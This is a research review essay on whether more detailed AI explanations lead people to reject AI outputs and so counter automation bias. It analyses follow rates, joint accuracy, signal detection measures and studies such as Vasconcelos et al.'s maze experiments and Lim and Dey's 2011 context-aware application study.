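# Do more detailed explanations make people disagree with an AI system, and does that counteract automation bias?

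## The claim, and how it can be tested

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's output over other information, including information that contradicts it. People who check an AI system's output sometimes accept it when it is wrong. One hope behind explainable AI, the field that builds systems that give reasons for their outputs, is that a good explanation will help people notice these errors. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) made a more specific claim in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, writing that "more descriptive, detailed explanations can lead users to disagree with the system". They called this "an opposite effect from automation bias" and thought it might help people avoid the bias.

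The sentence appears in a review of earlier work and is based on a 2011 experiment by Lim and Dey. In the paragraph just before it, Nourani and colleagues report that Bussone and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a study of a decision support system for clinicians. More detailed explanations raised trust and could lead to overreliance, while less detailed ones made users rely on themselves. Both findings may be sound, since the tasks and the explanations differed, but they support opposite choices for a designer deciding whether to lengthen an explanation.

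The reasoning also has a gap, because disagreement counteracts automation bias only when the AI's output is wrong. If users start rejecting correct outputs as well, they replace errors of over-reliance with errors of under-reliance.

### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Early evidence of automation bias came from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

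Those pilots made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output of the system. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot might overlook a drift in altitude that shows on the altimeter but sets off no alert. An explanation normally accompanies an output, so it bears more directly on commission errors than on omission errors.

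Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the output was available to the person. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when every instrument reading is consistent with it has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway. An explanation that prompts users to check the evidence could plausibly help with the weak form and do little for the strong one.

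Overreliance is a broader term for following wrong advice, whatever other evidence was available. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following correct advice while rejecting wrong advice. Some writers use "algorithm aversion" for a persistent habit of discounting a system's advice even when the system outperforms the person.

All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person's trust in a system may not match how they use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They point out that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may trust a system highly because it happens to agree with them. Lower trust ratings after a detailed explanation therefore do not establish that users disagreed with the system more often. Users may also disagree more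 often because they have spotted more errors, without having come to distrust the system.

### How well established the bias is for current AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), treats automation bias as a demonstrated effect for older automation, including both omission and commission errors. It is more cautious about AI. It reports evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report also notes that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

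Their main example is a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). People were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes toward AI. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had written the values themselves, errors included. Some participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. This group accepted more of the wrong values but also more of the correct ones, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics, so the extra effort did not make people less accurate overall.

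Other recent studies suggest that people fairly rarely switch to an AI's wrong answer, at least on some tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the rate at which people gave up their first answer for a wrong one from an AI was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups discounted correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with AI support. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgement. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was correct, so the experts' rate of accepting wrong advice could have been well above 7%.

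The bias also seems to depend on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of the bias, or none, in studies where domain experts did a task from their own work. Several studies that found the bias had paid online workers to judge outcomes in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

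If underreliance is in places the commoner error, an explanation that simply makes people disagree more could add to it.

### What "detailed" and "descriptive" can mean

A detailed explanation gives more of the system's inputs, reasons, uncertainty or steps than a shorter one for the same output. These additions are quite different. A feature attribution, which shows how much each part of the input counted toward the output, can cover three features or thirty. A written explanation can get longer without giving new reasons. A confidence display adds the system's stated probability or certainty that its output is right. An explanation can also show the steps between input and output, so that a user can check them one at a time.

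Different kinds of detail may not all have the same effect. Ten extra features give a user ten more things to question, some of them irrelevant to whether the output is right. A low stated probability casts doubt on one specific output, and extra words may only take time to read. *Transparent systems, opaque results* similarly distinguishes between showing the raw data behind an automated aid's advice, showing a confidence rating and teaching the user how the algorithm works. The full title of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that automation confidence information does not. If an experiment adds several kinds of detail at once, researchers cannot trace a change in behaviour to any one of them.

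Language models make it harder to separate output from explanation. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that their answers are both recommendations and explanations, and that fluent wording can make an answer seem more credible even when the reasoning is weak.

The word "descriptive" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Nourani and colleagues pair it with "detailed", so a more descriptive explanation is a richer one. Elsewhere, descriptive advice reports what the system found without recommending an action, while prescriptive advice recommends one. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on responsibility for AI-assisted choices, uses "descriptive" in this second sense, for systems that supply evidence and leave a person to make the value judgement about what to do.

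Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested descriptive advice in the second sense. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and to send either medical help or the police. Some participants saw a recommendation to call the police, while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The advice came from either an unbiased language model or one the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

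A recommendation from the biased model multiplied the odds that a clinician would call the police by 2.8, whereas a flag from the same model had no detectable effect. The unbiased model's recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.7 and its flags by 1.6. Among non-experts, flags from either model had no detectable effect. Flags therefore protected people from the biased model but also weakened the influence of the unbiased one. Adam and colleagues compared biased with unbiased models, not right with wrong advice, so their figures do not establish how much more flags reduced the influence of wrong advice than of right advice. The figures also do not support the claim that more detail increases disagreement, because a flag contains no more information than a recommendation.

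### Two follow rates and one accuracy

To test whether added detail counteracts automation bias, an experimenter needs to measure how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, for each version of an explanation. The follow rate is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the system's advice. Selective rejection is a fall in the follow rate for wrong advice with little or no fall for correct advice. Blanket distrust is a fall in both rates, regardless of how people feel about the system.

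Take a yes-or-no task and a system that is right in a share p of cases. A person who follows correct advice gets the right answer, and so does a person who rejects wrong advice, because only one other answer remains. The accuracy of person and system together is therefore

joint accuracy = p × (follow rate for correct advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − follow rate for wrong advice).

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and people given a short explanation follow 90% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, slightly below the 0.80 they would get by accepting all the advice. The table compares this starting point with three ways people might respond to a more detailed explanation. Overall agreement is the share of all cases in which the person's decision matches the advice.

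| Response | Follow rate, correct advice | Follow rate, wrong advice | Overall agreement | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Both rates fall by 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Only the rate for wrong advice falls | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Only the rate for correct advice falls | 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

People disagree with the system more than before in all three cases, but they decide better in only one. The last two rows have the same overall agreement, 0.80, but their accuracies differ by 12 points. An experiment that reported only how often people agreed with the system could not distinguish those two rows. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 8 included this rate among their measures.

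Measuring accuracy alone is not enough either. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) shows that two interventions can look equally effective while one makes people override the system more often and the other less often. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, point out that blindly following a system more often can raise people's expected accuracy without making them any better at telling right advice from wrong. With the 80% system, a person who goes from following 70% of all advice to following 90%, regardless of its quality, raises their expected accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74.

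The formula also gives a break-even rule. If a new explanation lowers the follow rate for correct advice, accuracy drops by p times that reduction. If it lowers the follow rate for wrong advice, accuracy rises by (1 − p) times that reduction. The explanation therefore improves accuracy only if the reduction for wrong advice is more than p/(1 − p) times the reduction for correct advice. For a system that is right 80% of the time, this multiple is four, so an explanation that lowers the follow rate for correct advice by 5 percentage points must lower the rate for wrong advice by more than 20. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the multiple is 19, so the better the system, the more any added disagreement must be concentrated on its errors.

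For a system that is wrong more often than right, the multiple is below one and indiscriminate scepticism improves accuracy. This matters for interpreting Beck and colleagues' finding that participants with negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate. Those participants rejected more suggestions, both wrong and correct. Four of the seven scored tables carried a wrong suggestion, so the multiple was 0.75. With a system that was right four times in five, the same participants might well have been less accurate than everyone else.

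Falls in the two rates can still mislead about what people have learned. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well a person tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence the person wants before saying yes (the criterion, c). If following the system counts as a yes, then

d′ = Z(follow rate for correct advice) − Z(follow rate for wrong advice),

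where Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. At the starting point in the table d′ is 0.76. Selective rejection, in the third row, doubles it to 1.53. Now imagine a user who only becomes more cautious, with d′ still at 0.76, and whose follow rate for correct advice drops from 0.90 to 0.70. On this model the follow rate for wrong advice drops further, from 0.70 to about 0.41. That could pass for a partly selective effect, although the user is no better at recognising errors, and joint accuracy falls to 0.68.

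*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied the theory to people's answers themselves. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between five versions of the interface, but the mix of errors changed. Participants who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked without AI. The estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues (0.34 on the scale of c, against 0.19 for a bare recommendation).

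Follow rates have a weakness too, because a person whose decision matches the advice might have given that answer anyway. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 address this by asking people for an answer both before and after they see the advice. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a wrong first answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. But many real systems show their output immediately, and people who have already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently.

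### Errors of unequal cost

Joint accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. If following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the break-even multiple shrinks to p/(1 − p) divided by k. For a system that is right 80% of the time and k = 4, the multiple is one, so the equal falls in the second row of the table would leave total harm unchanged. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) makes the corresponding point in signal detection terms, where the best criterion depends on sensitivity, how common the signal is, and the ratio of harms and benefits.

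*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes payoffs in its measure of reliance. It divides the gap between actual and ideal decisions into a loss from relying on the system too much or too little overall and a loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. The paper applies this framework to an earlier experiment in which people classified the sentiment of texts and answered law school admission questions, using AI recommendations with various explanations. It attributes most of the gap to participants accepting recommendations in the wrong cases, so making them more sceptical in general would have improved their decisions little.

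The harm often depends on the final mistake rather than on whether the person followed the system. A doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear and one who rejects a correct warning both leave a tumour untreated. For such tasks, an experimenter has to measure separately how often people follow positive and negative outputs before assigning harms to those rates.

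## Theory: why detail could raise or lower disagreement

More detailed explanations can lead people to reject more of an AI system's outputs or to accept more of them, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms for each effect. The mechanisms differ in what people learn from the detail. If the detail tells them something about a particular output, they can reject wrong outputs and keep following correct ones. If it only changes their opinion of the system, they will probably accept more or fewer of its outputs, both right and wrong.

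### How detail could increase disagreement

Detail can expose an error that the user can check. If an AI system gives only the total of an expense claim, a mistake is hard to spot, but a list of the items may show that the system counted a hotel bill twice. The list behind a correct total usually contains no such mistake, so this mechanism predicts that people who read the list will mostly reject wrong totals. However, a system may also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this being "right for the wrong reason" and points out that a user who notices the fault may reject the correct answer.

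An explanation can also show the system using a reason that the user thinks is irrelevant or unfair. Rejecting such outputs improves decisions only if bad reasons tend to accompany wrong answers. Sometimes they do, as in Fok and Weld's example of a lung cancer classifier that highlights a mark outside the lung. But Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that feature attributions did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study from the McCombs School of Business, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant information. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, which looks more like general distrust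 than selective rejection. Schoeffer and colleagues also found that when the reasons seemed relevant to the task, people relied on the system in ways that reinforced errors that matched stereotypes.

Detail about uncertainty can show users when the system is unsure of an output. If the system is less certain when it is wrong, this predicts that users will reject a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and a user who would otherwise accept everything rejects each answer marked as uncertain. If half of the wrong answers are marked, accuracy rises to 82% when a tenth of the correct answers are also marked, but falls to 74% when a fifth are. Language models may not be less certain when they are wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, reworded models' least confident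 answers to sound uncertain. This helped raters, who were themselves language models, no more than making every answer sound uncertain.

Finally, detail can make a system look simple enough to second-guess. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) asked 509 online workers to forecast demand for ten products, then showed them an algorithm's forecasts and let them revise their own. Everyone saw the same algorithm forecasts, which were the best possible given the data. People who were told nothing about the method moved 49.3% of the way from their own forecast to the algorithm's. Those who were told that it averaged the last ten periods moved 36.5% of the way, and those who read an explanation of a neural network moved 55.6%.

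The group that knew about the averaging also made forecasts with an average error 21% higher than the group without an explanation. All of its extra disagreement was harmful, because the advice could not have been better. The explanation described the method but not where a particular forecast might fail, so this mechanism should lead people to distrust the advice across the board. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, in *Keep It Mystic?*, had already found that explaining a simple, optimal algorithm improved people's understanding of it but reduced their use of its advice.

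People can also disagree with an AI without help from an explanation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Some overrode the AI because they already had a strong view of the answer. Others considered the features used in the explanation misleading, or inferred that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

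### How detail could reduce disagreement

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. This would make them follow both correct and wrong advice more often. It could explain why participants in Haubitz and colleagues' study gave more weight to a forecast from a neural network, although they rated their understanding of it at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.4 for the average.

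In *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2022) propose a model in which explanations raise trust, which increases automation bias, but also improve the user's understanding of when the system fails, which reduces it. In the model, the net effect could go either way. In a small pre-test where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, explanations tended to increase the bias.

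An explanation is also an argument, and a fluent one can persuade people of a wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners came to agree with other people's explanations even when the explanations were wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own knowledge, describes evidence that longer explanations made users more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the answers that judges prefer, may strengthen the effect. Zhu and colleagues followed one model through this training and looked at its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, specifically those that raters had failed to catch when they saw no reasoning. When raters saw the reasoning, they caught 72% of these wrong answers before the model's preference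 training and 60% after it.

Very long explanations may overload readers, who then defer to the system. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, note that showing everything inside a model can reduce understanding. However, overloaded readers might instead ignore the explanation and decide as before, leaving both follow rates unchanged.

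Reading the system's reasons first may also keep people from forming their own. Chen and colleagues thought this partly explained why feature attributions increased overreliance in their study. Examples of similar cases interfered less with how participants naturally reached a judgement. This effect should matter most when the advice is wrong, because a person's own reasoning would then have led to a different answer.

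### The effort of checking

People also have to decide whether to look for an error at all, which none of these mechanisms explains. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it. The first two take work, while accepting takes almost none but risks an error. People choose, not necessarily consciously, the option that seems to offer the best return. An explanation changes that choice only if it makes checking easier. If reading it takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no more reason to check than before.

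Vasconcelos and colleagues give no formula for this choice, but a simple one shows the logic. Let S be the effort of solving the task alone, C the effort of checking the answer with the explanation, q the chance that the AI is wrong, and L the loss from a wrong final answer, with S, C and L in the same units. Assume that solving and checking always give the right result, and that without an explanation the only way to check is to solve the task. Accepting the answer then costs qL on average, and solving costs S. Checking costs C + qS, because a person who finds an error still has to solve the task. Checking therefore beats accepting only if

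C < q(L − S).

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each error does harm equivalent to 10 units of effort, so accepting its answers loses 2 units on average. If doing the task takes 1 unit, people will do it themselves, and there is no overreliance for an explanation to reduce. If it takes 4, people without an explanation will accept the AI's answer. An explanation changes this only if checking takes less than 1.2 units, because people must still do the task themselves when the AI is wrong (2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2). This limit rises with the stakes and falls as the AI becomes more reliable. It is 0.3 for a system that is wrong 5% of the time, so people may ignore an explanation from a reliable system that they would have used to check a less reliable one.

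### Five maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The table gives differences in overreliance, with 95% credible intervals. Studies 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier studies. The estimates come from statistical models. They are not percentages and appear to be in log-odds.

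| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size; no path or a highlighted path | Overreliance higher without the path by 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) in small mazes, 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) in medium ones and 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) in large ones |
| 2 | 170 | Highlighted path or the same path in words | Higher with words by 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) in medium mazes and 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) in large ones |
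| 3 | 31 | How clearly the path showed the wall crossing | Higher without a path than with one that stopped at the wall, by 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36); zero overreliance when the path changed colour there |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | Higher with the small bonus by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size; highlighted or written path | Overreliance not tested; people gave up 17 more credits out of 100 for a path in medium mazes than in small ones, and 19 more for a highlighted path than a written one |

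In large mazes, if the estimates are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. The researchers also expected the highlighted path to reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions in medium mazes, but did not find a clear reduction. When the path was written in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no path. In this task, a cumbersome explanation did not impress or overwhelm people into accepting more wrong suggestions. The figure of zero in Study 3 comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw three wrong suggestions.

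These estimates cover only wrong advice, so they alone cannot show that people rejected wrong advice more than correct advice. Accuracy rose in large mazes when people saw the highlighted path, which is indirect evidence that they did. The system was right four times in five, so accuracy would have fallen if people had become equally less likely to follow correct and wrong advice.

The mazes favoured explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. Casolin and colleagues also object that this line of research ignored underreliance and did not compare people's choices with what they would have decided unaided. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped two experiments early, both using questions about Wikipedia passages, because they seemed to show no large effect. They suspect that even the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too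 easy because people could skim for key words. That may be right, but an account can fit almost any result if the effort of checking is estimated only after the results are in. Study 5 partly addresses this problem because it measured how much people valued each explanation.

Making checking easier may also not be enough when people learn their habits from colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated such a group. Easier checking did not reduce regret, the paper's measure of the harm from overreliance, but when checking was highly visible to others, nearly everyone did it.

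### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In a maze, for example, people can check a proposed route by following it, even though finding one may take a long search. Most feature attributions don't make checking easier in this way. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the system, but the reader still has to read the whole review to judge whether it is positive.

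On this view, more detail helps only if users need it to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI recommends one as the nearest. Showing the path to that exit hardly helps, because the user has nothing to compare it with. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

Fok and Weld also compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and people working with the AI achieved complementary performance in all five. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had appeared, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

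Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models' justifications for their answers. They scored how often raters correctly judged an answer after reading its justification. The score gave equal weight to correct and wrong answers, and to cases that raters had judged well or badly without the justification, with 0.5 as chance. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps or in simpler language lowered scores on school arithmetic by about 0.02 to 0.08. Adding new information raised scores. Pointing out where a justification conflicted with other attempts at the same problem raised arithmetic scores by 0.03 to 0.08, and flagging claims that a stronger model had failed to confirm raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

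The raters in these tests were language models, but a study of 19 students found no sign that ordinary justifications help people. The students judged 84% of mathematics answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. An explanation can therefore be easy to read and still hard to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it seem more authoritative.

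### Tasks where no explanation allows verification

Some answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, cannot be verified when the decision has to be made because they depend partly on future events. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications, one of which ends in default. The system gives the same advice and explanation for both, so it is wrong about one, but no user could reject only the wrong advice. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by whether the system was likely to outperform the person, rather than by how each case turned out.

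An explanation that doesn't let people verify an answer may still show them that the system is unreliable on similar cases. In Chen and colleagues' study, some participants saw two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the true answers. They accepted fewer wrong predictions than participants who saw feature attributions, and did better than either the AI or people alone. A wrong prediction on a similar case is a reason to doubt the present one, but doesn't prove it wrong.

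This result conflicts with a strict reading of Fok and Weld's claim, but it is weak evidence because the sample was small and thinking aloud may have made people more attentive. In a larger experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found that explanations with examples increased reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

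Experimenters can distinguish between these accounts by separately varying how long an explanation is and how easy it is to check. If people disagree because they check the explanation, making errors easier to find should make them follow wrong advice less often, while padding should have little effect. If explanations persuade people or signal competence, padding should make people follow both right and wrong advice more often. If people are reacting to how simple the system looks, even a one-line description of its method could make them follow both less often.

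Higher stakes should make people check more, as the maze studies that offered bonuses suggest, but they could also make people warier of all advice. These effects can only be distinguished by measuring how often people follow correct advice, which the bonus study did not report. If an explanation gives people nothing to check, higher stakes should not make them more selective about which advice they follow.

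Expertise could affect disagreement in several ways. Experts can recognise errors that novices miss, which should make their rejections more selective. They can also do the task alone with less effort, so an explanation may add little. People who overestimate their expertise may dismiss a simple method whether it is right or wrong, which field experiments can test. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced child welfare caseworkers followed algorithmic risk scores more closely than senior ones did. Any of these effects could produce that difference, and researchers can't tell them apart without knowing which scores were right.

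Another test is to ask people for an answer before they see the explanation. If the system's reasons displace the user's own, this should remove much of the effect. If people accept wrong advice because checking is too much work, it should help only those who put real effort into their first answer.

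## The 2011 experiment behind the claim, and its successors

Lim and Dey's 2011 experiment was about context-aware applications, programs that use sensors to infer a person's situation and act on it without a command. Lim's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, gives the example of a phone that recognises that its owner is in a conversation and suppresses incoming calls. If the phone stays silent at the wrong moment, its owner may not know why. Lim argues that such applications should be intelligible, meaning able to explain why they did one thing, why they did not do another, and what they would do if the circumstances changed.

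Sensor readings are uncertain, so even a well-built application will sometimes make uncertain inferences. In *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues thought such systems were unlikely ever to be perfectly reliable, and examined whether displaying a system's confidence would help people trust it. Lim and Dey suspected that explaining a very uncertain application could backfire by drawing attention to its uncertainty.

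### Low certainty and correct behaviour

Lim and Dey ran a large controlled study of how explanations affected people's understanding and impressions of two applications at different levels of certainty. One application responded to the user's location and the other to sound. Explanations helped when an application had high certainty, but did harm when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty.

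An uncertain application can still be right. For example, a phone that is only 55% certain its owner is in a meeting may silence a call at the right moment. Lim and Dey found harm in this kind of case. To counteract automation bias, explanations would have to reduce people's goodwill toward wrong behaviour, and Lim and Dey's main finding does not include that effect.

Lim and Dey did not limit the benefit at high certainty to cases where the application behaved appropriately when they summarised their results. If explanations also improved people's impressions of an application that was confident and wrong, they would even have made automation bias more likely.

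An earlier study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), with 211 participants, had found that explanations of why a system acted as it did raised trust. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on what it reveals about the system. Lim's thesis, which covers several years of this work, concludes overall that people are willing to use well-designed explanations and that these can improve both understanding and trust.

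### From lower trust to disagreement

Later papers describe the 2011 experiment in different ways. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) write in *Show or Suppress?* that showing high uncertainty lowered trust even when the system behaved correctly. This summary is somewhat more credible because Lim worked on both studies. A footnote in the same paper cites the experiment as one of two sources for the observation that people tend to trust AI too much. Nourani and colleagues cite it for nearly the reverse, as a possible protection against automation bias, and leave out the condition about certainty.

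It is unclear whether Lim and Dey measured agreement, because their own summary mentions only understanding and impressions. However, in *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) say that people in what appears to be the same experiment questioned a transparent system more and agreed with it less. They add that transparency may increase agreement when a system is highly certain. They also describe the system as hypothetical and say that participants read about or watched it. If so, any agreement in the study was probably a judgement about a scenario, which doesn't require deciding whether to use the system. For example, a person can say that a phone was wrong to silence a call without having to decide whether to leave the feature on.

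If people acted on their worse impressions of correct behaviour, and explanations did not change how they responded to wrong behaviour, underreliance would increase and overreliance would not fall.

Low certainty is also a poor reason on its own to reject an output. If an application answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 60% of the cases where it displays 60% certainty, a user who accepts all of these answers is right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a user who rejects them all. Rejecting an answer helps only if the user has other information that makes them more likely to be right than the application. With more than two possible answers, even one with a certainty below 50% may be the best guess. For example, if an application is 40% certain that a person is in the kitchen and gives each of six other rooms 10%, the kitchen is probably wrong but is still more likely than any other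 room.

Showing how certain an application is can still help someone who treats it as a cue to look for more evidence, as when the phone's owner glances at the calendar. Lim and Dey's finding suggests that people instead thought less of the application because of its uncertainty, at least in the impressions they reported.

### Showing uncertainty inside an explanation

Wang and colleagues returned to the problem ten years later with a task in which people made actual decisions. Participants played quality inspectors at a winery. A system predicted each wine's score from 0 to 100 using five chemical properties, and participants had to accept wines they thought scored above 50 and reject the rest. They also estimated each score themselves. Two of the readings, for alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain.

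The researchers compared five versions of the system. The first gave only the readings and the predicted score, with the uncertainty of each. The second, the baseline explanation, added a feature attribution, which listed how many points each property added or took away. The third also showed the uncertainty of each contribution. The fourth suppressed uncertain properties by shrinking their contributions and shifting some of the weight to the others. For one wine, this reduced the contribution of an uncertain alcohol reading from +2.5 points to +1.3. The fifth suppressed uncertain properties and also showed the uncertainty that remained.

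Each participant used two of the five versions, chosen at random, and judged 15 wines with each. The analysis covered 131 online workers who had passed a screening quiz. The table compares the four versions that gave explanations. A trust rating of 1 means participants "slightly agree" that they trust the system, and 2 means they "agree".

| Version | Seconds per wine | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust |
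|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline explanation | 15.3 | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Uncertainty shown | 18.3 | 12.0 | No significant difference from baseline |
| Uncertain properties suppressed | No significant difference from baseline | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Suppressed, with remaining uncertainty shown | No significant difference from baseline | 13.6 | 1.87 |

Citing the 2011 experiment, Wang and colleagues predicted that showing the uncertainty of each contribution would lower trust. With this detail, participants took about 20% longer, but their trust, confidence and decision quality did not differ significantly from the baseline. However, the study was not a close replication. Every version already showed the uncertainty of the readings and of the predicted score, so the extra detail only broke down uncertainty that participants could already see. The researchers also encouraged quick decisions, which left little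 time to use the extra detail.

Every prediction in the study was on the correct side of 50, so a decision was correct only if it matched the system's prediction. The share of correct decisions is therefore also the rate at which participants followed correct advice. Participants did not know that every prediction was correct, since the researchers had told them that the wines were borderline and that the system might be wrong. They followed the advice 84% of the time with the baseline explanation and 80% when the explanation showed uncertainty, but the difference was not significant. With suppression, the rate was about 93%.

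The study has no measure of how often people followed wrong advice, so it could have detected added underreliance but not a reduction in automation bias. Wang and colleagues explain that people would need feedback, many trials or strong knowledge of the subject to learn when to distrust the system, and they leave that question to future work.

This matters most for the suppressed version, which did best. It made the system look more certain, and people followed the system's predictions more often. They might also have done so when the predictions were wrong. The predicted scores were on average about 2 points from the threshold, while the system's median error was about 4 points, so an ordinary batch of such wines would probably include many predictions on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the system were right on 55% of them, and suppression made people 9 percentage points more likely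 to follow both right and wrong predictions. Accuracy would rise by 0.55 × 9 − 0.45 × 9, or 0.9 points, about a tenth of the gain in the experiment.

When the explanation showed the uncertainty of each contribution, participants who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the others. This is the closest the study comes to the 2011 result, because the less tolerant participants moved further from a system that was right about every wine. Wang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and they grouped participants using only a few general survey questions.

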